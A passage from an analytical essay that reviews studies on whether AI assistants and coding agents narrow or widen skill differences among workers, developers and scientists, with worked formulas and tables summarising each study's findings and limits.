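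As AI improves, p rises on any given task, so by this formula the gap on that task should shrink. But people also start giving better AI harder work, on which it may be right less often. The consultants with GPT-4 did worse on the task that was beyond its ability, and a newer model might do that task well but fail at a harder one. So AI may narrow skill differences on familiar work while widening them on new work.

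### Choosing among suggestions: entrepreneurs in Kenya

Workers can't check the answers to some problems. A shop owner who asks how to earn more gets a list of ideas, some good and some harmful, and has to decide which to try. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues) tested AI advice in this situation. Between May and November 2023, the study followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya who farmed or sold food, clothes and other goods. The researchers gave 322 of them, chosen at random, a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the other 318 a written training guide. They surveyed everyone's revenue and profit three times before the assistant became available and four times afterwards.

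The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no statistically significant effect on average. It also splits the owners at the median of their earlier performance. The assistant made those in the lower half do nearly 10 percent worse, while those in the upper half "may have benefited by over 15%". The two effects differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

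Regression to the mean can't explain this result, because Otis and colleagues compared low performers who had the assistant with low performers who didn't, and did the same for high performers. Regression to the mean would also have made the low performers appear to gain.

The evidence is stronger for the loss among weaker performers than for the gain among stronger ones. Otis and colleagues report p-values, corrected for testing several effects at once, of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had made no difference. Only the loss meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

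Low and high performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* gives examples. Low performers more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or spend more on advertising, which raised their costs or reduced their margins without bringing in enough new customers. High performers chose ideas that suited their business. An internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

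A simple formula shows how the same advice can have opposite effects:

change in profit = c × benefit − (1 − c) × harm

Here c is the probability that the owner picks a good suggestion. In an invented example, a good suggestion raises profit by 20 percent and a bad one lowers it by 20 percent. An owner with c = 0.25 loses 10 percent on average, and one with c = 0.9 gains 16 percent. On the writing tasks, almost any text from ChatGPT was usable, so choosing well mattered much less.

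The experiment randomized access to the assistant but not the owners' judgement. Owners with more profitable businesses may also have had more cash to act on the better ideas, since gaming accessories cost money and a price cut needs none up front. If so, better judgement would have helped the weaker owners less than the researchers' account implies. The surveys also covered management practices, innovation, time management and other possible explanations, and none showed an effect that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

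Otis and colleagues have also changed their explanation. In their February 2024 draft, they estimated the loss among low performers at 8 percent and attributed it to these owners asking for help with harder tasks. Their later explanation, that low performers made worse choices from similar advice, is plausible but came after the results. It rests largely on an analysis of the owners' messages and the changes they reported making.

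David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School, where he teaches, that people need expertise "as a complement to AI access". He added that there is some evidence human coaches can help those who lack it. A research group faces the same kind of choice when an AI proposes twenty experiments and the group has the computing power to run only two. If Holtz is right, groups with better research taste would gain more from the same list.

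### What reliance does to skill over time

The formulas so far treat each worker's skill as fixed, but Aouad and colleagues let it change with practice. In the simplest version of their model, output depends on the sum of the worker's effort, the worker's skill and the AI's help. Workers stop when the extra output is no longer worth the extra effort. When the AI improves, they reach that point with less effort. Skill grows faster with more effort and fades at a constant rate, so with better AI more workers end up at the lower skill levels.

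This can reduce total output even if workers at every skill level produce at least as much with AI as without it, because over time fewer workers are at the high levels. In the model, this happens when skill fades quickly, and Aouad and colleagues expect it for new and advanced skills rather than basic ones. They cite a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 17 percent lower on a test of what they had learned.

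In the model, reliance on AI might also split a workforce. Suppose a worker can produce at most 1 on a task. Each unit of effort adds one unit of output, and a worker would give up 0.5 units of output to avoid it. The weaker worker's skill is 0.2 and the stronger worker's is 0.6. Without AI, both work until they reach 1, which takes 0.8 units of effort from the weaker worker and 0.4 from the stronger one. The weaker worker practises more and so tends to catch up.

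Now both get an AI that completes the whole task 70 percent of the time and contributes nothing the rest of the time. The weaker worker can't tell when the AI has failed. A unit of effort adds output only in the 30 percent of cases where the AI fails, so it brings 0.3 on average and costs 0.5, and the weaker worker stops trying. This worker's output averages 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The stronger worker can tell when the AI has failed and steps in with 0.4 units of effort each time, so still always produces 1 and practises 0.12 units on average. AI has reduced both workers' practice, and the weaker worker's has fallen to zero.

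If people who make no effort lose skill faster than they gain it, those at the bottom stay there. People in the middle move up if they can check the AI's work and make enough effort to keep improving. Over time, the population gathers at the two ends of the skill range. Aouad and colleagues call this skill polarization and show that it does not occur if everyone is equally good at checking.

In this model, a more reliable AI can reduce the weaker worker's output. If the AI worked half the time, the worker would still make the full effort and produce 1. If its reliability rose slightly above half, the worker would stop trying and average output would drop to about 0.6. Output would recover only as the AI became reliable enough to make up for the missing effort.

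The polarization theorem shows that a split is possible but does not estimate how likely it is. Aouad and colleagues prove it for one simple relation between input and output, some rates of forgetting and some sets of skill levels. They show that the loss of output can persist when workers plan ahead or when each additional unit of effort is harder than the last, but they do not check whether the split also persists in those cases.

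Evidence from workplaces is mixed. When the customer-support assistant was unavailable, agents who had followed its advice closely kept more of their gains than other agents did. They had apparently learned from its suggestions. The model leaves out this kind of learning, because in it skill grows only through effort. But the assistant only suggested replies, and agents still decided what to send. An AI that finishes the whole task gives the worker less to practise or copy.

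## Does leveling survive the move from chat assistants to coding agents?

The assistants in the early studies only made suggestions, whereas a coding agent edits files, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again. That leaves the person to decide what to build, split it into parts, describe each part precisely and check the result. Experienced programmers have had more practice at these tasks than beginners, so the gains that novices made with chat assistants may not carry over to agents.

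An economic model by Ide and Talamàs implies that leveling won't survive the move to coding agents. Its central prediction, as Quispe and Xu (2026) summarise it in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, is that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable workers, while AI that only assists people benefits the least knowledgeable.

### What directing an agent requires

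Differences in checking matter more when an AI carries out many steps in a row. If any uncorrected mistake spoils the result, and mistakes in different steps are unrelated, the earlier formula for a worker who checks an AI's answers applies to each of the n steps in turn:

success rate = (p + (1 − p) × c)^n

As before, p is the share that the AI gets right and c is the share of its mistakes that the worker corrects. If p is 95 percent, a worker who catches 20 percent of the mistakes succeeds on 96 percent of one-step tasks, and a worker who catches 80 percent succeeds on 99 percent. On ten-step tasks, their success rates are 66 and 90 percent, so the gap between them grows from 3 points to 24.

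A more reliable agent shrinks this gap. If it gets 99 percent of steps right, the two workers succeed on 92 and 98 percent of ten-step tasks. But if they then give the agent fifty-step tasks, they succeed on 67 and 90 percent, and the gap is about as wide as before. Under these assumptions, whether agents narrow or widen the gap depends on whether their reliability improves faster than the tasks get longer.

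Interviews with programmers suggest that experience affects how people direct agents. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) studied ten senior engineers with at least five years' experience and ten juniors with no more than one. Five of the seniors helped choose a debugging task that required tacit knowledge. The juniors attempted it with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the other five seniors reviewed the juniors' instructions to the AI.

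On familiar work, both groups gave the AI small, specific requests. On unfamiliar work, juniors often relied on the agent too much, or tried to correct its mistakes with little sense of what was wrong. Seniors used it more selectively, for ideas or for low-level tasks. Because only the juniors did the debugging task, the study doesn't measure how much better the seniors would have done.

Skill at directing an agent is also partly separate from skill in the field. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) observed four engineers programming industrial robots with and without an agent, on two days eight weeks apart. The agent made them more productive only on one highly repetitive task, though their results with it improved between the two days. Experience with AI mattered more for success with the agent than experience in robotics. With only four participants, this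 is weak evidence, but it suggests that an expert new to agents could at first do worse with one than a less expert colleague who uses them every day.

### METR's trials

The best-known evidence that AI can slow experts down comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

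Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 percent. Tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed that it had cut their time by 20 percent.

The 19 percent slowdown is an average of proportional changes, and other ways of averaging give different figures. Suppose AI cuts one task from an hour to half an hour and lengthens another from 10 hours to 15. The average proportional change (a geometric mean) is a 13 percent saving, but total working time rises 41 percent, from 11 hours to 15.5. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds support for both "19 percent slower" and "24 percent more hours".

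The reanalysis also gives a 95 percent interval of −0.2 to +41.6 percent for the proportional slowdown, compared with METR's interval of about 2 to 39 percent. With only 16 developers, the choice of statistical method decides whether the interval includes zero. How often AI helped is even less certain. Because nobody did the same task both with and without it, the share of tasks on which AI saved time could be anywhere between 3 and 82 percent.

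A slowdown among experts fits leveling, but the trial had no less skilled group to compare them with. It also can't separate the effect of the developers' skill from that of the code they worked on, because experts often maintain the oldest and largest projects. Beginners working on the same code might have been slowed down even more.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new recruits from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18 percent and the new recruits' time by 4 percent, but both confidence intervals include zero (−38 to +9 percent and −15 to +9 percent). AI's effect seems to have improved since early 2025, but the estimates are too imprecise to show which group gained more.

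METR calls these results very weak evidence, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from them. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

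METR thinks these problems probably make the measured speed-up too small. They could also distort any comparison between stronger and weaker developers, in a direction that depends on which group is more likely to decline to take part. METR is now redesigning the study, and its options include shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning AI by developer instead of by task. Assigning it by developer would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects it would discourage even more of them from taking part.

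### What technical workers report about themselves

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI had changed their work. On three differently worded questions, the median respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI as without it. The median reported speedup was higher, at 3 times.

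METR asked about value because people can work much faster without producing much more of value. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long to build without AI, and works at the usual pace for the rest. Averaged over the week, that person is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters and would not have existed without AI, the value of the week's work has barely changed.

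Even the estimates of value may be too high. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but developers in METR's trial from that period believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR examined the seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work that two of them had produced with AI, and it is confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

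People who used AI more, had used AI tools for longer or worked at startups reported larger gains. This suggests that familiarity with AI matters, as it did among the robot programmers, though people who gain more from a tool are also more likely to keep using it. These results are weak evidence about how gains vary with programming skill, and even a breakdown by skill would be hard to interpret, because novices and experts may misjudge their gains by different amounts.

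### Who uses coding agents

AI-written code was common before agents were. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues, based on the work of 170,000 developers on GitHub, that AI generated about 29 to 30 percent of the Python functions written by US developers by the end of 2024. Most of the widely used agents appeared between November 2024 and May 2025, so this figure mainly reflects earlier tools that suggested code. It also measures how widely developers used AI, not how much it helped them.

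Microsoft's records on agents are more detailed because they include which engineers had access to the tools but didn't use them. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026. They could use GitHub Copilot CLI and, in some divisions, Claude Code, both of which take typed instructions at a command line.

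In any given week, Microsoft engineers at the two most junior levels had 13 to 14 percent lower odds of trying Copilot CLI for the first time than mid-level engineers did, while engineers one level above the middle had about 22 percent higher odds. In the customer-service experiment at Alibaba, the lowest-rated agents used the AI most, which was one reason the gap narrowed. Greater use by juniors can't have produced leveling at Microsoft, at least at the start.

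Colleagues' use of the tool had a far larger effect on adoption than rank did. Engineers' odds of trying it roughly tripled when more than a quarter of the people who shared their manager's manager were already using it. Engineers who wrote more code before the rollout were also more likely to start and to continue using it. Senior engineers who tried the tool were no more likely than mid-level ones to keep using it.

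One respondent to an internal survey called the tools "an especially good fit for experienced, senior developers" because they can divide up the work and review what the agent produces. The respondent doubted that juniors could use the tools as effectively. That opinion fits the pattern of adoption, but Microsoft's data on output don't support it.

### Who produces more with them

Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that other developers can review before merging. They first compared the output of engineers who used either agent in the second week of January with a forecast based on colleagues who never used one. The users merged 24 percent more pull requests than forecast, and the gain didn't clearly fade over four months.

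They then compared each engineer's weeks of use with the same engineer's weeks without it. At three days of use a week, mid-level engineers merged about 21 percent more pull requests. Engineers at more junior levels gained more, as did managers at more senior levels. By length of service, the newest employees gained the most, although people still learning a job improve anyway. Engineers may also use agents more in weeks when their tasks are easier. The study is therefore moderate evidence of leveling among engineers. It comes from employees of Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools.

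*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no such pattern at another company, a mid-sized software firm whose technical chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used the firm's records for 802 developers to estimate how much each person's output of pull requests rose after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months.

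| Role | Developers | Rise in pull requests after adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributor (below senior) | 163 | 27% |
| Senior engineer | 110 | 42% |
| Staff engineer | 55 | 39% |
| Principal engineer | 16 | 38% |
| Management | 42 | 86% |

Taken at face value, these figures show mild amplification among engineers. If senior engineers gain 42 percent and those below them gain 27 percent, the ratio between their outputs grows by about 12 percent. But the differences among the four engineering groups were not statistically significant, so the data are also consistent with equal gains. He and colleagues suggest that managers gained most because many had shipped little code before.

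The two studies' results may differ partly because they measure different things. Microsoft's figures show what juniors and seniors gain from the same amount of use, three days a week. He and colleagues' figures also reflect how much each person went on to use the tools. If senior engineers used AI more heavily, they could gain as much as juniors or more, even if each day of use helped them less.

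The age of the code mattered more than seniority. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent. In older ones, the estimated rise was 12 percent and could have been due to chance. Experts who maintain old systems may therefore gain little from AI because the code is old. This may also explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, which used mature projects.

Other studies of output are harder to interpret in terms of skill. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found larger gains among those who had been less active. But low activity is a poor sign of low skill, since an expert who contributes to public projects only at weekends counts as less active. The paper also cites two studies of agents, including Sarkar's study of the agent in Cursor, that found gains of 35 to 40 percent.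 These are average gains, which could occur whether agents narrow skill differences, widen them or leave them unchanged.

He et al. cite earlier research that found experienced developers got most of the gains. They also cite a finding that the ability to evaluate and debug AI's output remains concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens that gap.

### Quality and understanding

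Counting pull requests gives careful and careless changes equal weight, so the gap in useful work between strong and weak developers may be wider than the gap in output. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined this using 9,427 pull requests that coding agents wrote for open-source projects. They classed the 20 percent of developers with the largest share of their project's activity as core and the rest as peripheral.

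Core and peripheral developers used agents at similar rates, although some peripheral developers used them far more than anyone else. Core developers used agents mainly for documentation and tests, while peripheral developers divided their use evenly among documentation, tests, new features and bug fixes. Peripheral developers were also more likely to merge an agent's code without running the project's automatic checks, while core developers more consistently required the code to pass first. The study shows weaker verification by people who know the project less well, but it doesn't measure how many defects followed.

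Reviewers don't necessarily make up for this. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source pull requests co-written with AI, two thirds of which came from developers who owned none of the code they were changing. Most of these pull requests closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership were approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members' contributions. A study that counts merged changes would record this as a gain for less experienced developers, even if lighter review accounts for part of it.

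In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured understanding directly. They recruited 59 computer-science students and analysed the work of 54 who passed attention checks. Each student took a quiz on web programming and then had 50 minutes to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a website. A random half had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

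Among students with the chatbot, those who had done better on the quiz built more accurate websites. Among students with the agent, quiz scores made no difference, because nearly everyone did well. Judged by the finished websites, the agent leveled skill differences completely. But the task was short and the agent could do almost all of it, so a ceiling on the scores may have hidden some differences.

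Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own code while seeing only short excerpts of it. Those who had used the agent scored much lower than those who had used the chatbot. In both groups, students with higher quiz scores understood their code better, so the agent had not leveled understanding, although the websites did not show how much the students differed in skill.

All the students then had 20 minutes to extend their websites, using only the limited chatbot. Students who had used the agent did somewhat better because they started from more accurate code, but they did worse than other students whose code was equally accurate at the start. Prior skill made little difference among the students who had used the agent, which suggests that strong and weak students alike had trouble with code they hadn't written.

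Students have less experience than professionals, and the chatbot was more restricted than the ones people normally use, so the size of these effects may not carry over. But a research group often has to change its code repeatedly as results come in. If agents narrow the skill gap only for the first version, the gap could return when someone has to change the code.

### Working in unfamiliar languages

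Agents may help developers most outside their specialty. A good Python programmer may know almost no Rust. A chat assistant can explain Rust code, but the programmer still has to put the program together. An agent can write and test the code while the programmer describes what it should do and checks whether it works.

Quispe and Xu studied 5,346 GitHub developers, dating the start of agent use by the first change each labelled as co-written with Claude Code. In that month, the number of programming languages a developer used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 beforehand (the average was below one because developers published no code in some months). The number of languages new to them rose by 1.2.

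Part of the rise could be an artefact, because the agent's code counts as the developer's work. When Quispe and Xu excluded all changes written with Claude, about two thirds of the effect on the number of languages remained. A harder problem is that someone may install an agent because a new project needs an unfamiliar language, so Quispe and Xu call the result an association and don't claim that the agent caused all of it.

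Developers who had previously used few languages started using two to three times as many new ones as equally active generalists. This narrows the gap in how many languages specialists and generalists use, which is different from a gap in skill. In Quispe and Xu's model, an agent's work in a new language is worth nothing to a developer who can't specify and verify it. A strong Python programmer may be able to do this for Rust, while a beginner who knows only some Python may not. Agents could therefore close gaps between different kinds of experts without closing the gap between experts and novices.

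Quispe and Xu measure which languages people deliver code in, and don't claim that those people learned to write them. If an agent fails on a problem that requires real knowledge of Rust, a Python expert may be no more able to fix it than before.

### From code to finished product

A company's output of code can grow much faster than its output of working products. Demirer and colleagues estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. They compared each new user with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, before many people had such tools.

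| What developers produced | Output after adopting all three, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases (published versions of a program) rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work, such as review, that AI did not speed up as much. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution between the two, 0.25, which means that more of one does not easily make up for a lack of the other.

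With equal weights on code and human effort, which is an invented simplification, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

If code, human effort and output all start at 1, doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and ten times as much code raises it to 1.26. More code can't raise output any further unless people also do more. In this model, a tool that helps juniors write far more code adds little to the final product if later stages don't speed up.

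The products may not attract users either. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased, and a larger share fail to reach even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. Their data also exclude software that companies build for internal use, which includes most of the code in an AI laboratory.

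Work piled up in review at the firm that He and colleagues studied. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Their main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold rise, and two stricter methods give smaller effects that are not significant at the usual threshold. The extra pull requests were larger than earlier ones, so developers had not simply split up their work to meet the target.

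Over the same period, the firm's pull requests rose 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that measure wouldn't capture slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

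This limits how much leveling among juniors can help a team that still relies on people for review. Suppose only senior engineers can review reliably, and each can handle 20 pull requests a week. A team with two seniors can approve 40 a week and a team with six can approve 120, however many their juniors produce with agents. Agents would then make the number of seniors more important. If AI can also review well, this constraint disappears. The firm's reliance on automatic review tests that possibility, but its results so far cover only reversed changes and follow-up fixes.

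### Which results support leveling

The studies disagree partly because they compare different groups and measure different things.

| Study | Who differs | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | Students' prior skill | Accuracy of first website | Leveling |
| Balepur and colleagues | Students' prior skill | Understanding of the code | Skill gap remains |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Career stage | Merged pull requests at equal use | Leveling among engineers; senior managers also gain more |
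| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Career stage | First use of the tool | Juniors less likely |
| He and colleagues | Seniority | Pull requests after adoption | No significant difference among engineers |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Role in the project | Checks before merging | Peripheral developers check less |
| Quispe and Xu | Number of languages known | New languages used | Specialists expand more |
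| Becker and colleagues | All experienced | Time per task | No comparison by skill |

The student experiment is the clearest evidence for leveling because it measured skill beforehand and assigned the tools at random, but it covers one short task. Microsoft's data show that leveling in output can also occur in ordinary professional work, though they are weaker evidence about cause. He and colleagues, however, followed developers for longer, through a period in which AI came to write most of their code, and found no leveling by seniority.

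No study in the table shows AI widening the gap in output between stronger and weaker engineers. The evidence of widening gaps is in the surrounding skills: juniors start using agents later, people who know a project less well check the agent's work less, and weaker students understand that work less. These differences could reduce the value of what juniors produce, but none of the studies followed the code long enough to measure by how much.

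Senior engineers may be better programmers, but they may also know the project better, work on older code and do more reviewing. Each of these differences could raise or lower the gain from an agent, so a finding that senior and junior staff gain equally doesn't establish that stronger and weaker programmers do. An experiment to settle the question would measure programming skill in advance, give people of different skill the same long tasks, randomize whether they use an agent, and count the work needed later to repair the code.

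## Do weaker or stronger scientists gain more from AI?

Like scientists in other fields, AI researchers choose unanswered questions, design experiments and judge ambiguous results, so evidence about scientists is a closer guide to AI laboratories than evidence about support agents or writers. It is also harder to interpret. It is usually clear by the end of a chat whether a support agent solved the customer's problem, but it can take years to learn whether a scientific paper was right or useful. Most researchers who study science therefore count things that appear sooner, such as papers, revisions and citations. AI can raise all of these by helping scientists write, even if it doesn't help them discover anything.

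Scientific skill is also hard to measure. Researchers usually compare scientists by career length, country or h-index (the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each), all of which partly reflect advantages other than skill. A brilliant 27-year-old in Brazil has a shorter career, a lower h-index and perhaps less fluent English than a famous professor in Boston. If AI helps her more, it may be making up for a lack of contacts or fluency rather than a lack of ability.

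### Feedback on 31,000 papers

The best evidence of leveling among scientists comes from a randomized experiment by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*. They collected papers posted between January and June 2024 on arXiv, a public server for work that has not yet passed peer review. Within each of 150 fields, they randomly chose which papers would receive AI feedback. The analysis covers 31,020 papers whose authors had not already posted a revision when the feedback went out. Authors in the treatment group got an email linking to a private web page with a language model's review of their paper, alternative titles and a grammar check, while the control group got nothing.

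Over the next month, authors who received feedback posted 0.044 new versions per paper, compared with 0.039 for the others. That is 12.55 percent more, or about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The average includes authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger.

Wang and colleagues then split the papers by four characteristics. They also used a program that detects AI-written text to estimate how much AI went into the following year's papers by authors who had used little before.

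| Less established group | Rise in revisions | Rise in later AI use | p-values for the more established group (revisions / AI use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors only in non-English-dominant countries | 19.9% | 8.2% | 0.98 / 0.61 |
| Papers that cite fewer sources | 26.4% | 6.3% | 0.63 / 0.12 |
| Lower h-index | 20.2% | 7.0% | 0.31 / 0.33 |
| Shorter career | 18.9% | 6.2% | 0.28 / 0.22 |

The effects were statistically significant in all of the less established groups and in none of the more established ones. But this doesn't establish that the effects differ between the groups. For authors with a low h-index, the p-value for revisions is below 0.05. If it lies between 0.01 and 0.05, the effect is two to two and a half standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate). For authors with a high h-index, the p-value is 0.31, which puts the effect about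 one standard error from zero. If both estimates are equally precise, a difference this large would arise by chance between a quarter and half of the time, even if the feedback had the same effect on both groups.

The four splits all point the same way, but they aren't independent evidence because the same people appear in several rows. Many early-career authors also have a low h-index, and some work in countries where English isn't dominant.

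A revision also shows only that an author changed the paper, not that the paper improved, and nobody graded the papers before and after. The control group received no email, so some authors may have revised because a message reminded them of the paper. Wang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the authors they emailed also used more AI in later papers and made somewhat more substantive changes, while cosmetic edits hardly differed. However, the difference in substantive changes was only a tendency.

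Everyone in the treatment group received the same kind of feedback without having to ask for it, so skill at prompting couldn't affect the result. This helps the causal estimate, but it also removes one way stronger scientists might gain more when they use AI on their own, which is by asking better questions. The experiment therefore tests what happens when an institution hands out AI help. AI may narrow skill differences less among scientists who have to seek it out.

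The most likely explanation for the pattern is that established scientists already have colleagues who read their drafts, so an AI review adds little for them, much as the assistant added little for the best support agents. If so, the result matters less for AI companies, because a trailing developer with hundreds of researchers has plenty of people to comment on a draft, though they may be less expert than the leader's staff.

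### Who writes with AI

Observational studies also find that less established scientists have taken up AI writing fastest. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in more than two million biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, that share rose from 3.8 to 19.3 percent in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7 to 17.1 percent in papers from English-speaking countries. Because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the 2021 figures are probably mostly false positives.

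The rise was larger at lower-ranked institutions. It was also larger among corresponding authors (who usually oversee a project) if they had been publishing for less than 15 years or ranked outside the top 5 percent by number of papers or citations. But among first authors, who usually write the draft, seniority made almost no difference in non-English-speaking countries. Language mattered more than status for first authors, which suggests that much of what these scientists wanted from AI was help with English.

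Scientists whose use of AI writing rose most also published slightly more papers, and the gap in publications between the two groups of countries was narrower among heavy users. These results don't establish that AI caused the extra papers, because people with more papers to write have more use for a writing tool. Liu and colleagues also found larger increases among authors who had published AI research before 2023, so familiarity with the technology seems to matter as well as need.

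In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 144,930 papers in the PLoS and Nature families of journals. Papers with more signs of AI writing tended to have smaller teams with shorter careers, and received more citations in their first year. The usual citation advantage of large teams was also weaker among these papers. Zhang and colleagues warn that their measure may also pick up professional editing or differences in English. First-year citations reflect how visible a paper is, and readers can notice a clearly written paper sooner even if its findings are no more important.

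### Who moves into new areas

Established scientists may have gained more in choosing what to work on. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. They measured how far each new paper moved from its author's recent work by comparing the fields in its reference list with those in the author's papers from the previous three years:

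pivot size = 1 − (new references · earlier references) / (length of new × length of earlier)

Each list is a vector that counts references by field. A paper that cites the same mix of fields as before scores 0, and one that cites entirely different fields scores 1. If a geneticist who had cited only genetics wrote a paper with half its references from engineering, the paper would score about 0.29.

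The average pivot size rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025 among the most senior scientists but barely changed among junior scientists, whose papers show more signs of AI writing. Across all scientists, however, those whose papers showed more signs of AI writing tended to make larger pivots (a correlation of 0.23), so the difference between career stages doesn't mean that heavier users of AI made smaller pivots.

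Zheng and colleagues suggest that senior scientists have the expertise, contacts, money and freedom to use AI to change research direction. Junior scientists need to be known for something before they apply for a job or a grant, so they have reasons to stay in one area even if AI makes it easier to leave. If this is right, juniors are held back by their incentives, and we can't infer from the result how skilled they are with AI.

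The study can't attribute the change to AI because it doesn't observe who used AI or for what. Scientists whose papers show many signs of AI writing already worked across more fields before 2023, and the difference grew afterwards. Funding and habits of remote collaboration changed in the same years. The sample included only scientists with at least three publications before 2022, so by 2025 it contained no real beginners. Senior scientists moved more than junior ones, but seniority doesn't explain all of the differences. Less advantaged scientists moved more when compared by country, with the largest rise in pivot size, from 0.270 to 0.315, among authors in low- and middle-income countries where English isn't the main language.

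### Publishing more and discovering more

Individual scientists can gain from AI while their field learns less. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) summarises Hao and colleagues' study of 41 million papers. Scientists who adopted AI published 3.0 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.8 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics, and papers that cited it engaged 22 percent less with one another. Adopters may have been more productive or ambitious to begin with, so the career differences can't all be attributed to AI.

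James Evans, one of the researchers on that study, says in sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* that AI-assisted research so far produces good answers, while the frontiers of science need good questions. The guide *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) similarly reports that current systems do well on structured tasks with clear feedback, such as fixing a standard software problem or converting a file, and worse when they have to interpret unstated assumptions or judge whether a contribution matters. It also reports that the best systems scored only 37 to 39 percent on benchmarks of novel research code.

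Weaker scientists may therefore close much of the gap in the number or polish of papers but little of the gap in discoveries. Testing this directly would require records of individual scientists' discoveries before and after their employer introduced AI. Economists believed for six months that one study had such records.

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, he claimed that teams with AI produced 44 percent more new materials, filed 39 percent more patents and generated 17 percent more product innovations. He also claimed that the top scientists gained most, which would have been direct evidence that AI widens skill gaps in discovery. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists The Economist,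 The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service among those that cited the paper.

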